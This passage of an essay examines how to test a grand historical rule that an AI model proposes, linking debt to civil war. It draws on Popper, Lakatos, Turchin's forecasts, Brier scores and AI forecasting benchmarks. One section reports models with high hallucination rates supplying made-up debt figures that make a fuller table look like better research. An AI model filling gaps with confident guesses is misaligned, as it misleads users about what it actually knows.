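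The scoring depended on wording, so a broader conclusion was not necessarily unjustified. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and they had the text in front of them. A model drawing on its training has no text to check, so it could leave out more of the limits on a finding, but the experiment did not test this. If asked for its reasons, such a model might describe the historian's monarchies accurately without indicating that the original finding was only about them.

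### Whether the origin matters if the claim is true

A claim can be true regardless of how the model reached it, and useful even if the model's explanation is wrong. Chacón Sartori had a model try to speed up computer programs by changing instructions to the compiler, which translates code for the processor. The changes worked 72% of the time, but measurements supported the model's explanations only 41% of the time. In one case, the model predicted that a change would speed up a program by reducing failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of failed lookups stayed the same.

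When the model instead adjusted the training of neural networks, where it could see much more of the process, its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its changes worked only 60% of the time. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and Chacón Sartori estimates that the figures for explanations are uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points. Most causes are not visible in a historical record, so it is probably more like the compiler task. The debt rule could therefore be a reliable warning sign even if elites never fought over taxes.

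But the rule's origin affects which evidence we can count. If the model took the rule from Turchin, the states he used to develop his theory can't independently test it, even if they are not among the model's 20. If the rule held in other states, that would support it wherever it came from.

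## Theories of history that fit any outcome

Evidence from other states can support the debt rule only if that evidence could have contradicted the rule. The philosopher Karl Popper used this requirement to distinguish scientific theories from other theories. He traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when his friends admired three theories that seemed to explain everything: Karl Marx's theory of history, Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology of inferiority feelings.

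Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save it. A follower of Freud could say that the murderer suffered from repression and that the rescuer had redirected his impulses towards something admirable. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Each theory could explain every behaviour Popper could think of. He once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once, without meeting the child.

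Popper criticized Marxism for a different reason, which was that Marx had made testable predictions about the coming revolution, but when they failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper's model of a good scientist was Einstein, who predicted how far starlight would bend as it passed the sun and was prepared to give up his theory if careful observers found otherwise. Popper thought unfalsifiable theories could still have value, and he believed that Freud and Adler had seen much that was important, but he argued that the cases they explained did not test their theories.

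### How the debt rule stops being testable

The debt rule is testable at first, as Marx's predictions were, because a heavily indebted state that stayed at peace for 31 years would break it. A defender can gradually remove this risk by adding exceptions, each of which might sound reasonable to a specialist in that state. Twenty heavily indebted states have 1,048,576 possible patterns of civil war and peace, and the strict rule allows only the one in which all 20 have civil wars. If the defender may make exceptions for up to two states after seeing what happened, the rule allows 211 patterns. With up to five exceptions it allows 21,700, or 2% of the total, and with up to ten it allows 616,666, or 59%.

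A defender can also broaden the term "civil war". In the earlier example, a new case that fitted the rule had a likelihood ratio of 3. If "civil war" includes coups, revolts and riots in which someone died, perhaps 95% of large states have at least one of these in any 30 years, and 99% would if the rule were true. The rule will then almost never fail, but a case that fits has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, so it is almost no evidence for the rule.

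The probabilities a theory assigns to all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, so it can make one outcome more likely only by making others less likely. Suppose the possible outcomes are civil war, a coup, mass emigration and calm, each with a 25% chance if debt is irrelevant. A theory that assigns 91% to civil war and 3% to each of the others has a likelihood ratio of 3.6 if war comes and 0.12 if it doesn't. A theory in which debt creates "pressure" that is equally likely to lead to any of the four has a ratio of 1 whatever happens.

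The four outcomes would not be equally common in real history, so we should compare a theory's probabilities with the outcomes' ordinary rates. A theory that only reproduces those rates gets a ratio of 1. One that gives all four outcomes equal probability will do worse on average.

### Rules that can fit any pattern

*Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) connects Popper's falsificationism with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a set of rules can match whatever the outcomes. If we plot states by debt service and population and mark each one "war" or "peace", we can test the claim that a straight line separates the two kinds. Three states that don't lie in a row can't refute this claim, because some line will separate them however we mark them. Any four states can be marked in a way that refutes it. If they form a square,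 for example, no straight line separates war at two opposite corners from peace at the other two. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore three.

Suppose a model has 19 numbers for each of 20 states, such as debt, population and the price of grain. A formula that weights and adds these numbers can perfectly separate the states that went to war from those that stayed at peace, whichever states those were. It can fail only if the data have a special arrangement, such as points in a row. Each extra quantity lets the formula fit one more state in this way. If an AI model presented such a formula as a law of history, its perfect fit would not be evidence that the law is true.

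A single rule fixed in advance has a VC dimension of zero, because it predicts either war or peace for each state and can't fit both. The original debt rule is therefore easy to refute, but 20 states may not be enough to refute the vaguer claim that some rule of this kind is true.

Popper had his own measure, the dimension of a theory, which is the largest number of observations that can never refute the theory, however we choose them. For straight lines it is two, because three states that lie in a row and are marked peace, war, peace are enough to refute the claim. Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper may have made a mistake, or that he was interested in a different problem. The VC dimension helps someone who takes cases as they come and wants to know how well a rule will do on more of the same. Popper was thinking of a researcher who looks for the case most likely to refute the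 theory. For the debt rule, that researcher would start with the most indebted states known for their stability.

Popper also denied that passing a test makes a theory more probable. He would say only that the theory had survived. As Corfield and colleagues object, this leaves no way to say how far we should trust a well-tested theory, though everyone relies on astronomers' predictions of eclipses. Likelihood ratios are therefore more useful than Popper's verdicts to a finance minister deciding how far to trust the debt rule.

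### Why one failure may not refute a theory

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a theory alone, because they need other assumptions to get a prediction from it. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all our beliefs about the world. When a prediction fails, we can logically infer only that at least one of the beliefs behind it is false. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

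A peaceful, heavily indebted state likewise contradicts the debt rule only if the debt figures are right and the state counts as large. Popper proposed that researchers agree beforehand on what would count as a failure and reject repairs that only make a theory harder to test. The Neptune repair was good because astronomers could test it by pointing their telescopes at a predicted position.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories over time instead of a single theory. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of ideas that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers had expected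 the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised country and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

By this standard, exempting maritime states from the debt rule could be justified. A defender might argue that such states borrowed cheaply from their own merchants, and predict low interest rates in loan contracts that nobody had yet examined. If the contracts showed high rates, the exemption would look like an excuse. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so supporters of a degenerating programme could always hope it would recover. Lakatos accepted this, but insisted that they keep an honest public record of its failures. It is reasonable to require the same record for a model's rule, and easy to keep one if someone saves every version.

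### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin's work offers a real test case. His structural-demographic theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, distinguishes pressures that build up slowly from the sudden events that trigger a crisis, as in an earthquake. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, measure the pressure with a Political Stress Indicator, Ψ:

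Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) rises when wages fall relative to national income per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) rises when the elite has more members per government post and when their relative incomes fall. State fiscal distress (SFD) is national debt as a share of national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The three are multiplied together, so doubling any one doubles the product.

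In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists for forecasts, and Turchin replied that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the next decade. To test this forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted riots and anti-government demonstrations in an international database that ran to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010 in the United States and Britain, and they also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Violent unrest had been declining in these countries for 25 to 40 years, so Turchin had not just extended a trend. They finished their analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic or the protests over the killing of George Floyd could affect the results.

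However, the forecast included no measure of instability and no threshold. Turchin and Korotayev chose the measures a decade later, partly because revolutions and purges are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. They included demonstrations, which they defined as peaceful gatherings, although Turchin has elsewhere defined instability as collective violence. In the United States, demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010. Riots rose too, so including demonstrations didn't create the result, but a critic could fairly ask whether the forecast would have been counted as correct if only demonstrations had risen.

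The date was also loose. The retrospective treats the forecast as covering 2010 to 2020, but Turchin has often described it as a forecast for the 2020s. In *The Role of Finance in Our Structural-Demographic Crisis*, he wrote that several faster-moving drivers helped him pinpoint the early 2020s, including a 50-year cycle of violence that had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. According to the retrospective, the model behind the forecast left that cycle out. Readers in 2010 could not have checked this, because Turchin published the details of the model later, as he explains in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020).

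A vague forecast also makes it easy to claim success. In UConn Today's *Social Instability Lies Ahead, Researcher Says*, Turchin wrote that the 2016 presidential election "confirms this forecast", but the forecast did not include a winner. If he would have expected similar instability had Hillary Clinton won, the result had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The theory deserves more credit for predicting the rise in unrest itself, but how much depends on how likely a rise was anyway. If a rise was 90% likely under the theory and 50% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. The 50% may be too low, because unrest was unusually low in 2010 and a financial crisis had just shaken all five countries. The five countries also don't count as five separate successes because, as Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge, the modern world is too closely connected.

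They put more weight on about 20 studies of past crises, from the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring. They admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used some of the same data to build the theory, but say that most later tests used new data. Predicting unknown facts about the past is a legitimate test. But almost all of the cases studied are crises, so they can't show how often the same pressures built up and no crisis followed.

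### A forecast that could fail

In January 2017, after readers challenged him to be more precise, Turchin published *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He predicted that over five years the United States would have more than 100 fatal incidents of political violence and more than five deaths per million people. He wrote that if violence did not pass these thresholds by 2025, the theory was wrong. This prediction is much closer to what Popper wanted, although Turchin added that reforms could avert the violence.

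Turchin (2026) reported in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* that the latest five-year count of events had just exceeded 100, and took this as further support for the theory. He did not report the number of deaths, so the test is incomplete by his own 2017 standard. With about 340 million Americans, five deaths per million would be about 1,700 deaths, or an average of about 17 in each of 100 events.

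The count is uncertain because Seshat describes the 2010 to 2025 coverage of its source, the *US Political Violence Database*, as unfinished and invites people to suggest missing events. A thorough search for recent events could push the total past 100, a level that earlier periods would also have approached if searched as thoroughly. Passing 100 was also less surprising than the old figures suggested. In a comment under the 2017 forecast, the reader Mike Alexander compared the database with a list of mass shootings and estimated that rampage killings alone were already running at about 70 every five years.

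Turchin notes that individuals, not groups, instigated most of the recent violence. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), his earlier totals already included mass shootings, along with riots, lynchings and terrorism, under definitions that seemed reasonable but left plenty of room for choice. He therefore did not start counting such attacks to rescue the forecast. But lone attacks are weaker evidence for his theory than riots would be, because the theory is about mass mobilization and conflict within the elite.

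The theory is also more definite about how crises begin than about how they end. In *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (2025), Turchin compares a society approaching a crisis to a ball rolling down a narrow valley that then opens out, with exits ranging from peaceful reform to complete collapse. Hoyer (2025) describes a few societies that showed early signs of a major crisis but never fell into serious violence. These cases could count against the claim that the path into crisis is narrow, but no ending seems able to count against the theory as a whole. A model's claim may likewise include a testable part and a part that fits any outcome, so it helps to ask what each part rules out.

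Turchin's team plans to publish forecasts for twelve more countries. Those forecasts would be a much better test, particularly if each includes a date, a measure and a probability that others can score.

### Whether the course of history can be predicted

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that predicting the overall course of history is impossible in principle, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and we can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. If we could, we would know it already. He accepted conditional predictions in social science, for example that a government can't impose tariffs on food and also lower the cost of living.

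The debt rule is also conditional, so the argument doesn't exclude it, but new knowledge could still make it fail. A state with a central bank and an efficient income tax might safely carry debts that would have ruined a seventeenth-century king, and nobody then could have allowed for institutions they had not imagined.

In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated*, Turchin (2026) replies that even discoveries are partly predictable. Three geneticists independently rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900 and published within two months of each other, and the number of transistors on a chip has followed a steady trend for decades. He agrees that nobody can accurately predict societies far into the future, but attributes this to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, rather than to free will. He adds that groups are often easier to predict than individuals. For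 example, the number of suicides in the United States this year is predictable to within a small margin, even though nobody can say who will commit suicide tomorrow.

These examples weaken Popper's argument but don't defeat it. Biologists ignored Mendel's findings for 35 years, longer than the debt rule's whole time limit, and we can't predict from the trend in transistors what people will invent with them. But Popper has to show that new knowledge affects the particular outcome being predicted, as well as that the knowledge is unpredictable, and some links between debt and war may hold despite many inventions.

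The comparison with suicides is less helpful for civil wars. The total number of suicides is steady because it adds up many largely separate decisions, whereas one riot can set off another. Turchin himself warned in 2017 that a single large event could dominate the death count and that ruptures like the American Civil War were hard to predict. His theory may therefore be better at forecasting the number of small violent events than the wars that the debt rule is about.

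### Whether historical knowledge has to predict

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that explaining an event means showing that general laws and the conditions at the time gave reason to expect it. If debt explains a civil war, someone who knew the debts and the right law could have predicted the war. Historians rarely state such laws, and Hempel thought their explanations were usually only sketches to fill in later. He would have welcomed the debt rule because it is explicit, and asked whether it held in every state that met its conditions.

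William Dray replied in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that good historical explanations don't need such laws. A historian might say that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. The law that rulers with harmful policies become unpopular has exceptions, so Hempel's historian must add details about the policies, the wars and the state of France until the "law" covers only Louis XIV. A debt rule with an exception for every state that doesn't fit has the same problem. Dray thought historians often explain an action by showing why it made sense to the person who took it. On his view, we would test a model's account of a particular war by reading the letters and minutes of those involved. If the rebels never mentioned taxes or debt, and other reasons explained what they did, the account would be doubtful even if the rule fitted 18 states.

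Some historians still defend a similar position. In *New Acquisitions* (ACOUP, 2022), Bret Devereaux treats past cases as tools for thinking about current problems, not as predictions. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *On the wisdom of the historians* (Noahpinion) that historical analogies are theories and need testing. Smith is right about analogies used to predict, such as a historian's use of the fall of Greek democracies to warn about a modern one. But a historian can also use a past case to suggest a question, such as who holds a state's debt, without relying on a general law of history.

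John Lewis Gaddis takes a middle position in *The Landscape of History* (2002). He thinks historians do find patterns, but generalise for limited purposes, within an account of a particular time and place. He is wary of forecasts, and in his interview with Adamantidi he recalls studying failed efforts to predict how the Cold War would end. He would probably be more receptive to a claim that debt weakened certain seventeenth-century monarchies than to one about large states in general. He would test the narrower claim by checking how well the whole account fitted the surviving sources, including those that complicate it.

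The philosopher Carol Cleland has shown how researchers can severely test a claim about the past without predicting any future event. She argues that researchers in fields such as geology look for a "smoking gun", a trace we would expect if one account were true but not if its rivals were. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez reported unusually high levels of iridium, a metal much more common in meteorites than in the Earth's crust, in clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Together with later finds, such as mineral grains deformed by a violent shock, this evidence persuaded most geologists that an asteroid had struck. Cleland thinks this method works because an event usually leaves many separate traces, and any of several may be enough to identify it.

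Applying her method to one of the debt rule's wars would mean testing debt against a rival cause, such as a failed harvest. Revolt should have begun where the crown had raised taxes to pay its creditors if debt was to blame, and where grain was most expensive if hunger was. A model that can read thousands of tax rolls and market records could find districts where the two explanations predict different outcomes, and the evidence from those districts might have a high likelihood ratio. The records would have to be complete enough to show that no revolt took place where none was recorded, and the dispute over moralizing gods showed how easy it is to assume this wrongly. Even a clear result would explain only that war. To find out how often heavy debt leads to civil war, someone would still have to count the indebted states that stayed at peace.

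## What a record of calibrated forecasts says about a grand claim

Testing the debt rule against future cases would take decades, so someone who wants an answer sooner might look at the forecasting record of the model that proposed it. If the model has predicted elections and interest rates well, that record could seem to support its historical rule too.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

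The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If someone thinks the chance of an event is p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when q equals p.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability and resolution, we group the forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share and the share for all events. It is high if the forecaster can tell events that will happen from events that won't. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts.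 Uncertainty is the share for all events multiplied by one minus that share, so it depends only on the events.

Suppose 30 of 100 large states have a civil war over the next 30 years. One forecaster gives every state a 30% chance. Another relies on debt, and gives the 20 most indebted states a 90% chance and the other 80 a 10% chance. Of the 20 most indebted states, 16 have a civil war, as do 14 of the other 80.

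| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% for every state | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Relies on debt | 0.0065 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.154 |

A grand claim is useful only if it has resolution, meaning that it separates cases that turn out differently, so good calibration isn't enough. The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless to a finance minister, who would get the same number however much the state owed. The forecaster who relies on debt gives probabilities that are too extreme at both ends but still scores better, because debt separates the states that have wars from most of those that don't.

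### How well experts have done

Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) says the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically gave probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average they did about as well as someone who gave all three the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules.

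The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or credentials. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own fields, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit.

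Anyone who forecasts from the debt rule alone is behaving like a hedgehog. The rule may still be right about some things and wrong only when applied too broadly. A language model is harder to classify. Like a fox, it can argue for Marx, Spengler or Turchin on request, but a user can make it behave like a hedgehog with a one-sentence instruction to explain everything by debt.

More recent evidence comes from *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, published in 2023 by the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists. Teams received past data on subjects such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and made monthly forecasts for the following year. On average, the 86 teams in the first round were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as projecting the historical average, or than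 the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. That round began in May 2020, early in the pandemic, so the year was hard to predict. Teams did better if they knew the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues identified a small group of people who beat the other participants year after year. They called these people superforecasters, and AI developers now measure their systems against them.

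### Whether models match the best forecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known comparison. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half come from data series, including a database of armed conflict, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Because the events haven't happened yet, their outcomes can't be in a model's training text. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test and has Tetlock among its researchers, emphasises this advantage in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

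Early in 2026, superforecasters still led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, because a small real difference could easily produce similar values.

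The human scores in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, points out in *Not So Fast* that they date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. In earlier trials, teams beat individuals. The company also complains that some supposedly harder questions are about things like whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it does not seem to have published any results by early December.

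Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a tournament with a current human baseline. It compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hides from the bots. On a scale where 0 is a tie, the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, but the teams' scores were too close to show which team was better. The near-parity on ForecastBench is therefore probably not due only to its old baseline.

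### What a market price contributes

Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price with each market question, and that price is itself a forecast. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score for submitting the market price unchanged as a forecast. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

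That correction may be too harsh on the superforecasters and Cassi's system. Each beat the market price when tested alone, and other people had singled them out before Dominus began, so he hadn't found them by searching. But the superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions. They had also seen the prices, so the objection doesn't show that people forecast independently while machines copy the market.

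The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. The leading systems have search tools that these models lacked, and would probably score higher than 51.5 without a price. But there is no market for civil wars in the 2050s, so a model forecasting them would have no price to start from.

### Answering without knowing

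Forecasting tests require a probability for every question, so they don't measure whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rates do measure this. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The firm's late-October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave rates of 11% for that model, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

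Suppose two models each know 60% of the debt figures that the debt rule needs. If the first guesses at 59% of the rest, it will supply figures for about 84% of the states, and 28% of those figures will be false. If the second guesses at 4% of the rest, it will supply figures for about 62% of the states, and fewer than 3% will be false. The first model's fuller table could easily look like better research.

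Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the second-most correct answers on the same test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Developers also gain more from correct answers than from restraint, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding false answers in its overall index. The firm revised the questions in October, so we can't treat the rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September as a clear change in behaviour. The test also doesn't measure how confident the model was in each answer, so it is only a rough guide to calibration.

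### Whether skill at short questions carries over

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months, but their scores on those questions are weak evidence of whether they know any laws of history.

Suppose the ordinary chance of civil war in a large state is 30% over 30 years, and heavy debt raises it to 90%. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance in any three months is about 0.3% for an ordinary state and 1.9% for a heavily indebted one. A forecaster unaware of this effect would say 0.3% for both. On the indebted state, this mistake would add an average of (0.019 − 0.003)², or about 0.00026, to the forecaster's Brier score per question. Superforecasters' lead in early 2026 was more than 60 times as large. Accounting for the effect of debt would therefore barely improve a model's score, and a model could top the rankings without doing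 so.

Habits that improve short-range forecasts may even hurt when a model makes grand claims. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for forecasting the next three months, but a theory of collapse is about the times when the status quo ends.

A good overall record can also hide a bad one on the questions that matter. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A model could be similarly biased about laws of history. It might give 90% to 990 everyday predictions and to ten laws of history. If 900 of the everyday predictions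 and none of the laws turn out true, the model is still perfectly calibrated at 90%.

Forecasters with equally good short-range records can disagree widely about the long run. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

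The debt rule is also a conditional forecast, and models may be worse at those. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought models had improved but were still behind superforecasters. He also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One such forecast would not prove bad calibration, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain by luck. Past rates may be a poor guide when the process is changing, and public finance has changed a great deal since the seventeenth century.

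Researchers at the institute have found a way to test some of this directly using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to see what the change causes. This would give us histories whose true laws we know, so we could check whether a model can tell causes from coincidences. We would have little reason to trust a model's claims about France if it failed this test, though a model that passed might still fail with real states, whose rules nobody programmed.

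Forecasters could also look for early signs. From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional trees, a method in which experts name nearer events that would change their view of a distant one. If debt leads to war by dividing the elite over taxes, we might expect tax disputes in the legislature within five years of a state's crossing the debt threshold. Such disputes are common anyway, so their likelihood ratio might be low, but we could check forecasts of them within a working lifetime.

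### How many predictions a theory needs

We could judge a theory by its own predictions instead of by forecasting skill. Suppose we want to know whether a theory is right 80% of the time or only 60%, and we pass it if at least 25 of 33 independent predictions come true. A theory that is right 60% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing, and one that is right 80% of the time has about an 80% chance. With far fewer predictions, we would have to pass more mediocre theories or reject more good ones. A theory that makes one prediction a decade would need 330 years to complete the test. Turchin's team plans forecasts for twelve more countries, but these would still fall well short of 33.

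A short record of predictions can look better than it is. The Prediction Archive, a public database that uses AI to collect and mark people's predictions, adjusts for this by ranking people with a Wilson score (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Prediction Archive*). A common version of the score is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate. Someone with five hits out of five gets 57%, and someone with 80 out of 100 gets 71%. The score corrects for the number of predictions but not for their difficulty, so a person could score well by repeatedly predicting that the sun will rise, an example from Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

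A bolder theory needs fewer cases to test it. If the debt rule gives a 90% chance of war where the ordinary rate is 30%, five independent states are enough. At least four of the five would have wars 92% of the time if the rule is true, and only 3% of the time if debt is irrelevant. But if the ordinary rate is 80% and the rule still gives 90%, we would need about 83 states. How long the test takes depends heavily on a rate that historians would have to estimate first.

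A model could also build a record on laws of history in general. If people tested 100 laws it had proposed and five held up, that would justify the 5% prior we made up for the debt rule at the start. This record would be far more relevant than the model's record on interest rates, though it would need updating with each new model.

### Checks that need no outcome

We can find some errors in a model's forecasts before any of the events happen. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and we can test for this by asking the model related questions. Civil war within 30 years can't be less likely than civil war within ten, and the chances of war and of no war must add up to 100%. Suppose a model put both at 60%. Someone who bet on its forecasts would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if war comes, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't.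 They would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1, whether or not war came.

A less obvious check on the debt rule is whether it fits the model's other estimates. Suppose a model estimates that a quarter of large states are heavily indebted, that 90% of those will have a civil war within 30 years, and that 20% of all large states will. The indebted states that have civil wars would alone make up 22.5% of all large states, so the estimates contradict each other. A model that derived the rule from accounts of famous collapses could easily make this mistake, because it may never have compared the rule with the ordinary rate of civil war.

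In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated checks for incoherent forecasts, measuring incoherence by how much a trader could profit from it. Models with more coherent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, which makes the checks a useful early warning of poor forecasting. But this correlation comes from ordinary forecasting questions. Using it to judge a proposed law of history assumes that skill on those questions carries over to such laws.

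Passing the checks shows only that the answers could all be true together. If the model raised its figure for all large states to 37.5% and put the risk for lightly indebted ones at 20%, its answers would be coherent. Another model's answers would also be coherent if it gave heavily indebted states a 10% chance of war, lightly indebted states 40%, and all large states 32.5%. These two models contradict each other about debt, and arithmetic can't show which is right. A developer could also add a step that adjusts a model's probabilities until they cohere, without giving it any new information about states.

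Comparing several forecasters has a similar limit. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they put the chance at 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement makes a careless mistake less likely, but they could still share a bias, as could AI analysts trained on much the same writing.

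## How to design a held-out test and what a pass is worth

Even after comparing models' answers, we still need to check the debt rule on new cases. A held-out test does this with cases that played no part in forming the claim, such as ten states the model never examined. It isn't obvious why success with those ten should count for more than success with the original 20, and philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century.

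### Whether prediction counts for more than accommodation

A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if the author did not. William Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes also called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. He thought people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the theory stronger.

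On this view, only our background knowledge and the logical relation between theory and evidence count, not when or how someone thought of the theory. The philosopher Colin Howson defended this view with an example. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 300 are black. If we then propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, we have built the claim to fit the draws, yet the draws support it very well.

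Patrick Maher's best-known example supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person's last prediction far more, because someone who correctly calls 99 tosses probably has a reliable method. In his 1988 paper *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher lists Leibniz, Duhem and Kuhn among those who thought that already known evidence supports a theory less than evidence the theory predicted. John Worrall answers in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher has not shown that the order in time matters in any scientifically significant way. For Worrall, what matters is whether the author used the evidence to build the theory, so an old fact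 can still be a good test.

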